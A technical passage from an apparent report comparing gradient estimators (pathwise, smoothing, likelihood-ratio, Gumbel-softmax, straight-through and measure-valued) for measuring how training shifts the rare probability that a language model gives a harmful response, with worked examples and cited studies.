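The pathwise estimator often has low variance because it uses the derivative of f at each sample. For f(x) = x at θ = 0, the pathwise estimate is 1 for every sample, which is correct and has zero variance. The score-function estimate is X², which also averages 1 but has variance 2. If we add a thousand routine tokens, each contributing an independent score of variance 1, the score-function variance rises to 1,002. The pathwise variance stays at zero because noise that does not affect f does not enter the derivative.

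Mohamed and colleagues give a general bound showing that the pathwise estimator's variance is at most a constant times the square of the steepest slope of f, regardless of the number of parameters. When f is steep, the estimator can lose its variance advantage over the score-function estimator. For f(x) = sin(10x), the pathwise variance is about 50 and the score-function variance is about 0.5. An indicator function is the extreme case because it jumps between 0 and 1.

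### Why the estimate is zero for a harmful event

For the harmful event, f is the indicator of X > 3.719. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where a sample lands with probability zero. The pathwise estimate is therefore zero for any number of samples, while the true derivative is 0.000396. The standard error computed from the samples is also zero, so it gives no sign that the estimate is wrong.

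The mistake is in moving the derivative inside the average. A derivative is the limit of difference quotients, and for a step of size ε the quotient here is

[1(ε + Z > 3.719) − 1(Z > 3.719)] / ε.

The quotient equals 1/ε if Z falls in the interval of width ε just below the threshold, and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.01, it is 100 about four times in a million. With ε = 0.0001, it is 10,000 about four times in 100 million. Its average is close to 0.0004 in both cases. But for any fixed Z below the threshold, the quotient drops to zero once ε is smaller than the distance from Z to the threshold. Averaging over Z first and then letting ε shrink to zero therefore gives 0.000396, while letting ε shrink first and then averaging gives 0.

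The dominated convergence theorem is usually used to justify swapping the derivative and the average. It requires a single function of Z that has a finite average and is at least as large as every difference quotient. For Z just below the threshold, the largest quotient is 1/(3.719 − Z), which has an infinite average, so no such function exists.

### The boundary formula

The true derivative comes entirely from samples at the threshold, which a small change in θ moves across it. Let Y be the outcome, y the threshold, and G the sensitivity of the outcome, meaning the derivative of Y with respect to θ when the noise is fixed. Au and Cao (2025), in *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient*, prove that

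dp/dθ = (density of Y at y) · E[G | Y = y].

To prove the formula, we consider a small step ε. It moves Y to about Y + εG, so the event becomes Y > y − εG. Among samples with sensitivity G = t, the step adds those with Y between y − εt and y. Their probability is εt times the density of Y at y for that group. (If t is negative, the step removes samples instead.) Averaging over t and dividing by ε gives the formula.

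In the threshold example, every sample has G = 1 and the density at 3.719 is 0.000396, which equals the derivative from the exact formula.

Au and Cao warn that the result looks like the chain rule but is not, because y is a fixed number that does not depend on θ. The result uses the average sensitivity at the threshold, which can differ a lot from the average over all samples. One of their examples, slightly simplified, is Y = √(1 − α²) · X₁ + α · X₂, with X₁ and X₂ independent standard normals. Changing α moves almost every individual outcome, but Y remains standard normal, so no threshold probability changes and the average of G at any threshold is zero. A training step could likewise change which random draws lead to a harmful response without changing how often harmful responses appear.

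The formula does not yet give an estimator, because a simulation almost never produces a sample with Y exactly equal to y.

### Smoothing the indicator

The most direct remedy is to replace the indicator with a smooth curve and apply the pathwise estimator to that. Let the curve be Φ((X − 3.719)/h), a normal distribution function that climbs from near 0 to near 1 over a few multiples of the bandwidth h. The contribution of each sample is then

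(1/h) · φ((X − 3.719)/h),

which is large near the threshold and negligible a few bandwidths away. In effect this is the boundary formula with near misses standing in for samples at the threshold. Au and Cao reach the same estimator, with each term multiplied by G, and call it kernel smoothing.

The bias can be computed exactly in the threshold example. Smoothing with bandwidth h has the same effect as adding independent normal noise with standard deviation h to X, which raises its variance from 1 to 1 + h². The estimator's mean is the density of this noisier variable at 3.719. With h = 0.25 this is 0.000577, about 46% too high. With h = 0.1 it is 0.000422, about 6.6% too high.

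The relative variance per sample is about 1,630 for h = 0.25 and 6,480 for h = 0.1, compared with about 10,030 for the score-function estimator. The first two figures make smoothing look better than it is, because they divide by the square of the smoothed estimator's own mean, which is larger than the true derivative. Dividing by the square of the true derivative gives about 3,460 and 7,360.

Whether smoothing helps depends on the number of samples. For h = 0.25 the score-function estimator has the smaller total error above about 31,000 samples, and for h = 0.1 above about 620,000. Even the best bandwidth does not change the picture much:

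| Samples | Best bandwidth | Total relative error, smoothing | Relative error, score function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 0.2 | 69% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.084 | 10.4% | 10.0% |

Smoothing is therefore clearly better than the score function only where neither estimate is very useful. Its disadvantage also grows with the number of samples, N. Torii and Novotny, in *A Priori Error Estimates for Local Reliability-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, show that the error shrinks like N^(−2/5) for smoothing with the best bandwidth and like N^(−1/2) for the score function. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 316 times as many samples with smoothing and 100 times as many with the score function. A finite difference with shared random numbers has the same slow rate as smoothing. Torii and Novotny conclude that derivatives are harder to estimate when the parameter enters the event than when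 it enters the distribution. That holds for the methods they compare, but some of the repairs below avoid the slower rate.

### Why rarer events need smaller bandwidths

Torii and Novotny find that the bias is proportional to h² times the third derivative of p. In the threshold example, with c for the threshold, the relative bias for small h is about

h² · (c² − 1)/2,

which grows as the threshold moves further into the tail. The reason is the shape of the bell curve. At 3.719 − 0.25 the density is about 2.5 times its value at the threshold, and at 3.719 + 0.25 it is about 0.38 times. The excess below the threshold outweighs the shortfall above it, so the average over the window is too high. Further out the curve falls more steeply and the imbalance gets worse.

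With c = 4.753, where p is one in a million, the bandwidth of 0.25 gives a bias of 89% instead of 46%. Keeping the bias at 6.6% requires lowering h from 0.1 to about 0.077. The relative variance per sample is then about 670,000, roughly a hundred times higher than before. Nearly all of the increase occurs because fewer samples fall near the threshold, and the rest comes from the narrower window.

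The third derivative of p is unknown in practice, so the bandwidth has to come from a rule of thumb. Au and Cao use Scott's rule, which sets it to the standard deviation of Y times (4/(3N))^(1/5). This rule is optimal for estimating a normal density as a whole, but the tail needs a smaller bandwidth. For 1,000 samples and a standard deviation of 1, the rule gives a bandwidth of about 0.27, which causes a bias of about 53% in the threshold example.

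Au and Cao address the scarcity of samples separately, by generating them with Subset Simulation. This method works towards the rare event in stages, each about a tenth as probable as the last. They weight the samples from each stage by that stage's probability, so one run gives both p and its derivative at every threshold it reaches. This reduces the variance but not the bias from the bandwidth. They also report cases that remain noisy. In a model of a five-storey building, the stiffness of one storey has no effect on the response in 80% of samples, so few samples are informative, even among those near the threshold.

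### Conditioning on part of the noise

Smoothing is biased because it adds noise to the problem. Smoothed perturbation analysis, which Gong and Ho introduced in 1987, instead uses the randomness already present. It simulates part of that randomness and calculates the exact probability of the event conditional on the simulated part. If this conditional probability is a smooth function of θ, the pathwise estimator of its gradient is unbiased.

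Suppose Z in the threshold example is the sum of two independent normal parts U and V, each with variance 1/2. Given U, the probability of the event is Φ((θ + U − 3.719)/√(1/2)), which is smooth in θ. The expected value of its derivative over random draws of U is exactly 0.000396, and the relative variance per sample is about 115, nearly ninety times lower than the score-function estimator's. The reduction depends on how much of Z's variance comes from V, which the calculation integrates out exactly. If V contributes only 1% of the variance, the relative variance is about 6,900.

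A suitable split can be hard to find. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2018) note in *A New Unbiased Stochastic Derivative Estimator for Discontinuous Sample Performances* that the right choice depends on the problem, and that the conditional probability may itself require further simulation. For a language model, the natural split is to sample a response up to some token and then use the model's exact probabilities for the next one. If a response is harmful exactly when its first token is "Sure", a single run of the model gives p and its derivative without sampling. But harmfulness rarely depends on one token at a known position, and when it depends on hundreds of later tokens, an exact calculation over one of them removes little of the variance.

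### Moving θ out of the event

Other fixes rewrite the problem to avoid differentiating the indicator. The simplest is a change of variables. For example, changing Z > 3.719 − θ back to X > 3.719 returns θ to the distribution, where the score-function estimator works. Simulation researchers call this pushing the parameter out, and it requires an explicit formula for the substitution.

The generalised likelihood ratio method of Peng and colleagues does not need that formula. It proceeds in three steps:

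1. Replace the indicator with a smooth function and differentiate under the integral, as in the pathwise estimator.
2. Use integration by parts to move the derivative from the smooth function onto the density of the noise.
3. Let the smoothing shrink to zero.

The second step must come before the limit. Without it, the limit fails for the same reason as before, because the slope of the smooth function grows without bound at the jump. After the second step, the expression contains the smooth function but not its derivative, and the smooth function converges to the indicator. The result is an average of the indicator times a weight. If f now denotes the density of the noise, the weight in the threshold example is −f′(Z)/f(Z) = Z. At θ = 0 this equals the score, so the method gives the score-function estimator, with the same variance.

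Integration by parts also leaves a surface integral at the edge of the noise's range. It vanishes if the density falls to zero there, as the normal density does but the uniform density does not. Ren, Fu and L'Ecuyer (2025), in *Stochastic Derivative Estimation for Discontinuous Sample Performances*, avoid the surface integral in many such cases by starting from the Leibniz rule, the formula for differentiating an integral whose limits move. They treat the event as a region of integration that changes with θ, then convert the flow across its boundary into an average over its interior.

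One of their examples has two random inputs between 0 and 1, and the event occurs when both are below θ. If the inputs are independent and uniform, p = θ² and the derivative is 2θ. Their estimator is 2/θ when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, so its average is θ² · 2/θ = 2θ. In this example, the generalised likelihood ratio method puts the whole derivative into the surface integral. Estimating that integral generally takes extra samples with one input fixed at 0, but these aren't needed when the inputs are independent. A companion paper, *Generalizing the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Method Through a Push-Out Leibniz Integration Approach* (Ren and Fu, 2025), shows that the earlier generalised likelihood ratio estimators are special cases of the Leibniz approach.

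All of these estimators are unbiased, and their errors shrink at the faster rate of N^(−1/2) as long as the variance of the weight is finite. When the estimate is the indicator times a weight, the argument that separated counting noise from score noise also applies here, so the relative variance per sample is at least (1 − p)/p. The uniform example attains this minimum. At θ = 0.01, where p = 0.0001, its relative variance is 9,999. These methods correct the pathwise estimator's bias, but they still need many samples when the event is rare. Conditioning can reduce the number needed because it replaces the indicator with a probability.

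### Sampled tokens

A language model chooses among discrete tokens, so its output changes in jumps as θ varies, however the judge scores it. The Gumbel-max construction expresses each choice as a deterministic function of θ and noise. It adds independent noise to each token's logit and picks the token with the largest sum. If the noise for each token is a Gumbel variable, −ln(−ln U) with U uniform between 0 and 1, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. With the noise fixed, a small change in θ almost never changes the chosen token, so the derivative of that token with respect to θ is zero for almost every sample.

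The generalised likelihood ratio method works on the Gumbel noise but has no advantage over the score-function estimator. Given the chosen tokens, its weight averages to the token's score but varies randomly around it, so the method's variance is at least as high as the score-function estimator's.

The Gumbel-softmax relaxation smooths the choice by replacing the largest sum with a softmax of all the sums divided by a temperature τ. The result is a mixture of tokens that approaches a single token as τ approaches zero. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) states that the gradient is unbiased for the relaxed problem but biased for the original one, and that lower temperatures tend to reduce the bias and raise the variance.

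We can see how large these effects are for a rare event in the model that only complies or refuses. Let the probability of complying be p = 0.0001. The true derivative with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), and we can calculate the relaxed derivative directly.

| Temperature | Average estimate divided by true derivative | Relative variance per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.2 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 1,590 |
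| 0.1 | 1.02 | 16,200 |

The score-function estimator is unbiased here and has a relative variance of 9,999, so the relaxation at temperature 0.1 has both more bias and a higher relative variance. The bias also depends on how rare the event is. At temperature 1, the relaxed derivative is a third too low when p = 0.5 but about seven times too high when p = 0.0001. A temperature tuned on common outcomes can therefore be badly wrong for rare ones.

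*Autoregressive Differentiable Method for Integer Programming* (2026) attributes the variance at low temperature τ to rare switching events. The gradient comes from a region whose width is proportional to τ, and its size there is proportional to 1/τ. The paper also notes that in a model that generates one element after another, switching an early element changes the context for all later decisions. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) measured how the bias builds up in a simulation of interacting agents. At temperature 1.0, the average estimate drifted steadily away from the exact gradient as the number of steps grew. At 0.1 it stayed close, but individual estimates were noisy. The best compromise in that simulation was 0.5. The drift is relevant to language models because their responses can run to thousands of steps.

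### Straight-through estimators

Many functions of a text cannot take a mixture of tokens as input. Straight-through estimators use the sampled token to compute the output, but compute the gradient as if the token were the model's vector of probabilities, which is smooth in θ. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes this as replacing the derivative of the sampling step with the identity matrix, which makes the estimator biased. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) remarked that estimators in this family tend to have low variance but were not known to be unbiased for any gradient.

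*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) explains that the plain straight-through estimator is unbiased for a first-order approximation of the true gradient, which replaces the difference in f between two tokens with the slope of f at one of them. This approximation can be very inaccurate for rare events. Number refusal 0 and compliance 1, and let f be a smooth score with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, so that it agrees with the judge on both. If f(x) = x, the straight-through estimate is exact. If f(x) = x³, its average is only 0.0003 times the true derivative when p = 0.0001, because the estimator nearly always takes the slope at 0, where x³ is flat. The two scores differ only between 0 and 1, where there are no real responses for the judge to score.

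A popular variant uses the Gumbel-softmax mixture for the gradient. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) shows that its bias is proportional to the gap between the real token's embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model) and the mixture's embedding. With f(x) = x, this variant is no longer exact and has the same bias as in the table above.

### Finite-order relaxation

*Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, October 2026) proved that no choice of weight can fix this in general. A pathwise estimator for a variable Z has the form w(Z) · f′(Z), where w does not depend on f. Suppose Z takes isolated values, and choose a smooth f that is 1 at one of them, 0 at the others, and flat at all of them. Then f′(Z) is always zero, so the estimate is zero for any w. But the average of f is the probability of the chosen value, and its derivative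 with respect to the distribution's parameters need not be zero. A verdict that is flat around every real text is a function of this kind.

He and Wu then require the estimator to be exact only for polynomials up to some degree D. Among the weights that meet this requirement, they choose the one with the smallest mean square, which also has the smallest variance. Solving a small system of linear equations gives this weight in closed form. For a Poisson count Z with mean λ, when the parameter is ln λ, the weight for D = 2 is (Z + λ)/2. The estimator needs neither a temperature nor a relaxed sample. In a model with a linear decoder, where D = 2 is exact, the standard deviation of the error in individual gradient estimates was about a fifth of that for a tuned competitor designed for Poisson variables.

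For other functions, He and Wu bound the bias by the size of the derivative of order D + 1, so the method suits smooth functions that a low-degree polynomial fits well. A jump from harmless to harmful is far from smooth. Raising D does not always help, because it requires at least D possible values and because the variance of the fourth-order Poisson weight grows without limit as λ goes to zero, which is when counts are rare.

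The choice between complying and refusing has two values, so D can be at most 2. The second-order estimator averages the slopes of f at those two values. For f(x) = x³, this gives 1.5 times the true derivative, which is much closer than the straight-through estimate. However, the whole estimate comes from the rare samples in which the model complies, so the relative variance per sample is 9,999 again. The straight-through estimator had low variance only because it did not account for those samples.

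### A differentiable score in place of the judge

All these relaxations need the slope of f, but f has no slope when the judge returns a label. A common substitute is a reward model, a language model that gives each response a numerical score we can differentiate by backpropagation, but using one adds further errors.

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) analyses two ways of passing a reward gradient through discrete tokens in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The first gives the reward model a mixture of token embeddings. The reward model then scores an input unlike anything in its training data, and the distance from the mixture to the nearest real token measures how far off the input is. The second gives the reward model a real token but sends the gradient through the mixture, so the gradient is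 evaluated at one input and applied to another. Both errors grow as the model becomes less certain about the token. The paper's method interpolates between the two inputs, with more weight on the real token when the model is uncertain. It gave higher rewards than earlier methods on models with 7 billion parameters. However, a biased gradient can still lead to better responses, so this result does not show that the method can measure a shift in p, which requires an unbiased gradient.

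Even an exact gradient of the average score is not the derivative of p. With StrongREJECT's cut-off of 0.75, if fine-tuning moved 1% of answers from 0 to 0.25, the average score would rise by 0.0025 but p would not change. If p were 0.0001, that rise would be 25 times as large as p. When the event is rare, the average score mostly reflects variation among harmless responses. Applying a steep curve around the cut-off brings the score closer to the verdict, but this is smoothing with a small bandwidth and has the variance described above.

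### Greedy decoding over random prompts

When a model samples its responses, there is little reason to use pathwise methods, because the score-function estimator works without these approximations. With greedy decoding over random prompts, however, θ affects only which prompts fall in the event, not the distribution of prompts. The score-function estimator is then zero for every sample, and the derivative has to come from how the event's boundary moves with θ.

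In the experiments of Wu and Hilton on how often a target token becomes the model's top choice, let Y be that token's logit minus the highest of the others, so the event is Y > 0. Backpropagation gives the sensitivity of Y to the parameters for each prompt, and the boundary formula becomes

dp/dθ ≈ (density of Y at 0) · (average sensitivity of Y among prompts where Y is near 0).

This is an approximation because p is, strictly speaking, a step function here, but it is a good one if very many prompts lie close to the boundary. The prompts that matter are near ties, where the target token narrowly wins or loses, and they are about as rare as the event.

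Wu and Hilton's simple baseline treats the gap as normally distributed and extrapolates from ordinary prompts, so it doesn't need to search for near ties. Differentiating its formula gives the same answer as the boundary formula if the gap and its sensitivity are jointly normal. Otherwise, the baseline assumes that the trend among ordinary prompts continues to the boundary. This assumption can fail when a parameter matters in only a minority of cases, as in the building example.

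*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) offers a way to reach the boundary. It studies the same event over the same range of probabilities, but describes the event as a region in the space of the model's final-layer activations, the numbers from which the model computes its logits. Activations vary continuously, so a sampler can move towards the region in small steps, as in Subset Simulation. The method estimates p, not its derivative. Combining it with Au and Cao's weights to estimate the derivative would also require the sensitivity of the gap to θ, which depends on the prompt behind each activation. A sampler that works only with activations does not supply that prompt.

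The approach also works only for events with a continuous margin, such as the gap between logits for a single token. A long greedy response depends on a sequence of token choices, and a small change in θ can flip an early near tie and change everything after it. The severity of the whole response therefore jumps and has no useful gradient with respect to θ.

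## The measure-valued estimator

The measure-valued estimator expresses the derivative of the model's distribution as a scaled difference between two other distributions, samples from both, and compares how often each produces a harmful response. It does not need the slope of a severity score, and it does not weight responses by their scores. The idea dates to Pflug's 1989 work, and simulation researchers also call it the weak derivative. For a language model, the amount of computation depends heavily on how many parameters and token positions the estimator has to cover.

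### Splitting the derivative

A small change in θ makes some responses more probable and others less. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the total rate of increase equals the total rate of decrease. Let c be that total. Dividing the increases by c gives a probability distribution π⁺ over the responses that become more probable. Dividing the decreases by c gives a distribution π⁻ over the responses that become less probable. Then

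D_v π_θ(y) = c · [π⁺(y) − π⁻(y)].

Multiplying by the indicator and summing over all responses gives

D_v p = c · [P⁺(A) − P⁻(A)],

where P⁺(A) and P⁻(A) are the probabilities of the harmful event under the two distributions. The estimator draws responses from each and puts the observed frequencies in place of the probabilities. A frequency is an unbiased estimate of a probability, so the whole estimate is unbiased.

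The estimator can handle the jump in the verdict because it never differentiates the indicator. For continuous outcomes, Mohamed and colleagues state the identity for bounded continuous functions and note that it extends to functions whose jumps have probability zero under both parts. The indicator of X > 3.719 jumps at a single point, so the identity applies to it. The estimator also gives the correct derivative of the mean for the uniform distribution between 0 and θ, where the score-function estimator gave −1/2. In that case c is 1/θ, the positive part always returns θ, and the negative part is the uniform distribution itself, so the derivative is (1/θ) · (θ − θ/2) = 1/2.

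Other splits are possible, since adding the same distribution to both parts leaves their difference unchanged, but the overlap raises c. The split above, in which no response belongs to both parts, is called the Hahn–Jordan decomposition. It has the smallest possible c, and Pflug suggested it as a generally low-variance choice.

### The threshold example

The density of X is φ(x − θ), and its derivative with respect to θ is (x − θ) · φ(x − θ), which is positive above θ and negative below it. The area of the positive part is 1/√(2π), so c is about 0.399. If we divide each part by c, the distance r from θ has the Rayleigh density r · e^(−r²/2). The normalized positive part is therefore the density of θ + R, and the normalized negative part is the density of θ − R, where R is a Rayleigh variable.

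At θ = 0, the positive part exceeds the threshold with probability e^(−3.719²/2), or 0.000992, and the negative part never does. Multiplying this probability by 0.399 gives the exact derivative, 0.000396. The estimate is a constant times an indicator with probability 0.000992, so its relative variance per sample is (1 − 0.000992)/0.000992, or about 1,007. A relative error of 10% takes about 100,700 draws from the positive part, compared with 1.003 million for the score function. An evaluator who did not know that the negative part was harmless would have to sample it too, doubling the number of verdicts.

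The gain arises because π⁺ favours outcomes in proportion to their scores, and harmful outcomes have large scores here. For a rare event, the mean square of a one-sample estimate is close to c · E[1_A · |S|], compared with E[1_A · S²] for the score-function estimator. The constant c = 0.399 replaces one factor of |S|, which is about 4 among harmful samples.

Much of this advantage disappears in a direction that barely affects harm. In the earlier example of a training step that mostly changes formality, harmful responses have scores with magnitudes around 1, and the relative variance falls only from about a million to about 320,000. Both parts then produce harmful responses, so each sample also needs two verdicts.

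The estimator does not have bounded relative error either. Its relative variance per sample at threshold t is e^(t²/2) − 1, which grows without limit as t increases. At t = 4.753, where p is one in a million, the relative variance is about 80,500, compared with about a million for the score-function estimator, so the advantage has grown only from a factor of 10 to a factor of 12. At t = 0, every draw from the positive part exceeds the threshold and none from the negative part does, so a single pair gives the exact derivative.

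### Forcing one token

We cannot sample whole responses directly from π⁺, because a response's score is known only once it is complete. But the split is easy to calculate for a single token. Let π_k be the probability of token k, z_k its logit, and h_k the probability that the response is harmful if token k is forced and the model writes the rest. The overall probability of harm from this point is h̄ = Σ_j π_j h_j.

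Under the softmax, raising z_k increases the probability of token k at the rate π_k(1 − π_k) and lowers that of every other token j at the rate π_k π_j. The derivative of the probability of harm is therefore

π_k(1 − π_k) · h_k − Σ_{j≠k} π_k π_j h_j = π_k · (h_k − h̄).

The constant is π_k, the positive part always picks token k, and the negative part samples a token from the model as usual. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives* (2011) gives a formula of the same form for the actions of a controlled system, with costs in place of harm. The positive and negative parts overlap because the negative part can also pick token k. Removing the overlap changes the constant to π_k(1 − π_k) and restricts the negative part to the other tokens.

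Forcing a token can remove most of the variance caused by the rarity of harm, but not the part that comes from rare events later in the response. In the model that only complies or refuses, with p = 0.0001, one forced compliance and one forced refusal give the exact derivative, while the score-function estimator has a relative variance of 9,999. Suppose instead that token k has probability 0.001, that it leads to harm one time in ten, and that no other token does. Then p is again 0.0001, but the measure-valued estimator has a relative variance of 9, because a response with k forced is still harmful only one time in ten.

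### Branching within a response

The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so by the product rule its derivative has one term for each position. At position t, let π_j be the probability of token j and s_j its score along a direction v. The positive part is a distribution over the tokens with positive scores, proportional to π_j s_j, and the negative part is a distribution over the other tokens, proportional to π_j |s_j|. The constant c_t is half the average of |s_j| under π. As with whole responses, running the model on the same text at θ and at θ + εv gives all the token scores.

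The estimator then works in three steps:

1. Sample a response from the model.
2. At each position t, keep the text before it, draw one token from the positive part and one from the negative part, and let the unchanged model finish both versions.
3. Judge both, subtract the negative branch's verdict from the positive branch's, multiply by c_t, and add up the results over all positions.

Krishnamurthy and Snow (2026), in *Efficient Counterfactual Estimation of Conditional Greeks via Malliavin-based Weak Derivatives*, give this sum for simulated price paths. They also describe a version that needs less computation. It branches at one random position, chosen with probability q_t, and divides the result by q_t. This estimate is unbiased as long as every position can be chosen.

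Branching at every position of a 1,000-token response requires 2,000 continuations averaging about 500 tokens each, or about a million tokens in total. If the model branches at one random position instead, it writes about 500 tokens before the branch and 500 in each of the two continuations, or about 1,500 in total.

### One direction or billions of parameters

These counts are for one direction. Each parameter has its own positive and negative parts, so a full gradient needs two continuations for every parameter at every position. For 8 billion parameters and 1,000 positions, that is 16 trillion continuations for one sampled response.

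Backpropagation can reduce the number of forced continuations. *Analysis of Measure-Valued Derivatives in a Reinforcement Learning Actor-Critic Framework* (van den Houten, van Krieken and Heidergott, 2022) applies the measure-valued estimator only to the mean of the action distribution and uses the chain rule for the parameters that determine that mean. In a language model, the corresponding quantities are the logits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, the evaluator would still need about 100 million forced continuations.

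Estimating the derivative along a single fine-tuning direction v is a much smaller problem. The only parameter is the distance moved along v, so one pair per position is enough, however many of the model's parameters v changes. The result is the rate at which harm changes along v. A developer cannot use it to find a safer direction, so it is useful for measurement but not for training.

### Shared random numbers and the choice of position

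The same model generates the rest of both branches, so they can share random numbers for all later tokens. With the Gumbel-max construction, for example, they share the noise added to each logit. If the branch token matters little, the two continuations tend to contain the same tokens and receive the same verdict, which makes the difference between their verdicts zero. With independent random numbers, one branch will occasionally be harmful by chance while the other is not, and the difference will be nonzero.

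We can calculate the size of this effect by putting 1,000 routine tokens, each with a score of variance 1 as before, ahead of the final draw of X in the threshold example. If the continuations are independent, each branch at a routine token draws its own X, and these irrelevant draws produce nearly all the noise. Sharing random numbers between the branches makes them draw the same X, which removes the noise from routine tokens.

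| Method | Relative variance per sample | Tokens per sample | Relative variance for one million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function, all tokens | 650,000 | 1,000 | 650 |
| Score function, final draw only | 10,030 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Branches everywhere, independent | 204,000 | 1,000,000 | 204,000 |
| Branches everywhere, shared random numbers | 1,007 | 1,000,000 | 1,007 |
| One random branch, shared random numbers | 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
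| Branch at the final draw only | 1,007 | 1,000 | 1 |

For the same number of tokens, branching at every position is worse than the plain score function, even with perfectly shared randomness. The tenfold advantage returns only if the evaluator knows which position decides the verdict, and the evaluator could then also use that knowledge to drop the routine scores from the score function. When a model usually refuses a request, the deciding position is plausibly among the first few tokens. An evaluator can branch at those tokens more often and still give every other position a small chance, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

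Real branches will diverge more than these. A different token changes the probabilities of the next one, and once the two texts diverge, the shared noise has less effect. Sharing can also increase the variance, as Mohamed and colleagues found for some functions when they reused one Rayleigh draw in both parts. For the average of X, the positive part gives R and the negative part −R, so their difference is 2R, which has twice the variance that independent draws would give.

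*GradInf* (2026) expresses several gradient estimators as choices of coupling. For a yes-or-no draw, it constructs a measure-valued estimator by pairing the sampled value with its opposite. When the draw is a token, the same idea can avoid generating one of the two continuations, because the response the model has already written serves as one branch.

### Experiments with the three estimators

The direct comparisons come from control tasks and finance. In *Policy Gradient using Weak Derivatives for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bhatt, Koppel and Krishnamurthy used the branching scheme to train a controller with continuous actions. Each update ran two simulations from the same state, one starting with an action from the positive part and the other with an action from the negative part. Both then followed the current policy. Their bound on the expected variance is lower than the score function's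 for common types of policy, and the method learned better at swinging a pendulum upright.

Van den Houten and colleagues avoided the full simulations by running one step from each of the two actions, with a shared random number, and using a critic to estimate all later rewards. They compared this with a score-function version on two tasks, with ten runs of 500 epochs each, and measured the variance by repeatedly estimating the gradient without updating the model.

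| Task and estimator | Average reward | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, score function | −194 ± 16 | about 100,000 |
| Pendulum, measure-valued | −167 ± 11 | about 1, falling to 0.1 |
| MountainCar, score function | 88 ± 1 | about 100,000 |
| MountainCar, measure-valued | 92 ± 0 | about 0.01 |

The measure-valued version took 2.6 times as much computing time as the score-function version on Pendulum and three times as much on MountainCar. Its variance was at least 100,000 times lower, but its rewards were only slightly better. Part of the gap in variance may come from a missing baseline. The paper's conclusion describes the score-function version as having one, but the printed algorithm doesn't subtract one. Without a baseline, a large average reward inflates the score-function variance, whereas it cancels in the measure-valued version's difference between two branches. When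 harm is rare, baselines hardly help, so the measure-valued version gains almost nothing from this cancellation.

Carvalho and Peters (2022), in *An Analysis of Measure-Valued Derivatives for Policy Gradients*, gave the score function a baseline and found a much smaller difference between it and the measure-valued estimator. They used a control problem with two state variables and one action, where the true gradient is known, and compared the size and direction of each estimate with those of the true gradient. The pathwise estimator was the most accurate. The measure-valued estimator was slightly better than the score function, and both needed roughly the same number of samples for a low error.

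Carvalho and Peters then added a rapidly oscillating error to the critic. The pathwise estimates got worse as the oscillation sped up, and training slowed or failed, but the frequency did not affect the other two estimators. This matches how the pathwise estimator behaves on steep functions. In larger simulated robotics tasks, with 25 random seeds, a measure-valued version of Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, performed about as well as the original pathwise version. The computing times were also similar, because the pathwise version has to backpropagate through the critic.

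*Efficient price sensitivity estimation of financial derivatives by weak derivatives* (Kloeden and Sanz-Chacón, 2010) reports significantly lower variance with the measure-valued estimator than with the score function or finite differences, though the computation it requires is sometimes not negligible.

These studies support the claim of lower variance, but their rewards are frequent and mostly smooth. Trying a second action from the same state is easier with a language model, which can continue from any saved text, than with a physical system such as a robot, which cannot easily return to an earlier state. A critic would reduce the compute needed for the branches here too, if it could predict very small probabilities of harm.

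### Variance that stays constant with path length

The variance of the score-function estimator grows with response length. Krishnamurthy and Snow (2025), in *Malliavin Calculus with Weak Derivatives for Counterfactual Stochastic Optimization*, state that the measure-valued estimator can avoid this growth. They simulate a continuous random process in small steps, branch at one step, and run both branches with the same later noise. The effect of the branch fades, so the difference between the two outcomes stays bounded however long the path is. They tested this on an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which random noise pushes the state away from zero and a restoring force pulls it back. The variance of the measure-valued estimator stayed flat, while that of the score-function estimator rose linearly. The 2011 paper on constrained decision processes had already reported a gap in variance of several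 orders of magnitude for systems with finitely many states.

The 2025 result has four conditions:

- The rules of the process are known.
- Its coefficients are smooth and bounded.
- The process is exponentially ergodic, meaning that it forgets its starting point exponentially fast and settles into a stationary distribution.
- The path starts in that stationary distribution.

The 2026 paper removes the last condition by choosing the branch point at random, but still assumes "mild ergodicity" in its argument. It also reports flat variance for a Black–Scholes stock price, which ergodicity cannot explain because the logarithm of that price has no stationary distribution.

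A language model meets the first condition because its token probabilities are known and change smoothly with θ. It meets neither the condition on forgetting nor the one on the starting distribution. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning*, measures forgetting with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is 0 if the next state does not depend on the current one and 1 if some pair of states can never lead to the same next state. The state of a language model is the whole text so far. Two different texts of the same length remain different whatever tokens follow, so the coefficient is 1. Krishnamurthy's error bounds contain the factor 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is this coefficient, so they are infinite. A response also starts from a particular prompt, not a stationary distribution.

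The verdict may depend little on most tokens, even when the later text depends on them. Two responses that differ in one routine word will usually receive the same verdict, though a different opening word may turn a refusal into compliance. Even if most tokens have little effect on the verdict, a single random branch may not have constant variance. The 2026 paper bounds the difference between the branches, but the estimator also divides this difference by q_t, which multiplies it by T when all T positions are equally likely. If only a fixed number of positions affect the verdict, the variance is then proportional to T, as it is for the score function. Constant variance requires either branching at every position, which means generating about T² tokens, or concentrating the branches on the positions that affect the verdict.

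The constant-variance result also describes only how variance changes with length. Even where it holds, the relative variance still grows as the event becomes rarer.

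## Importance sampling for the gradient of a rare-event probability

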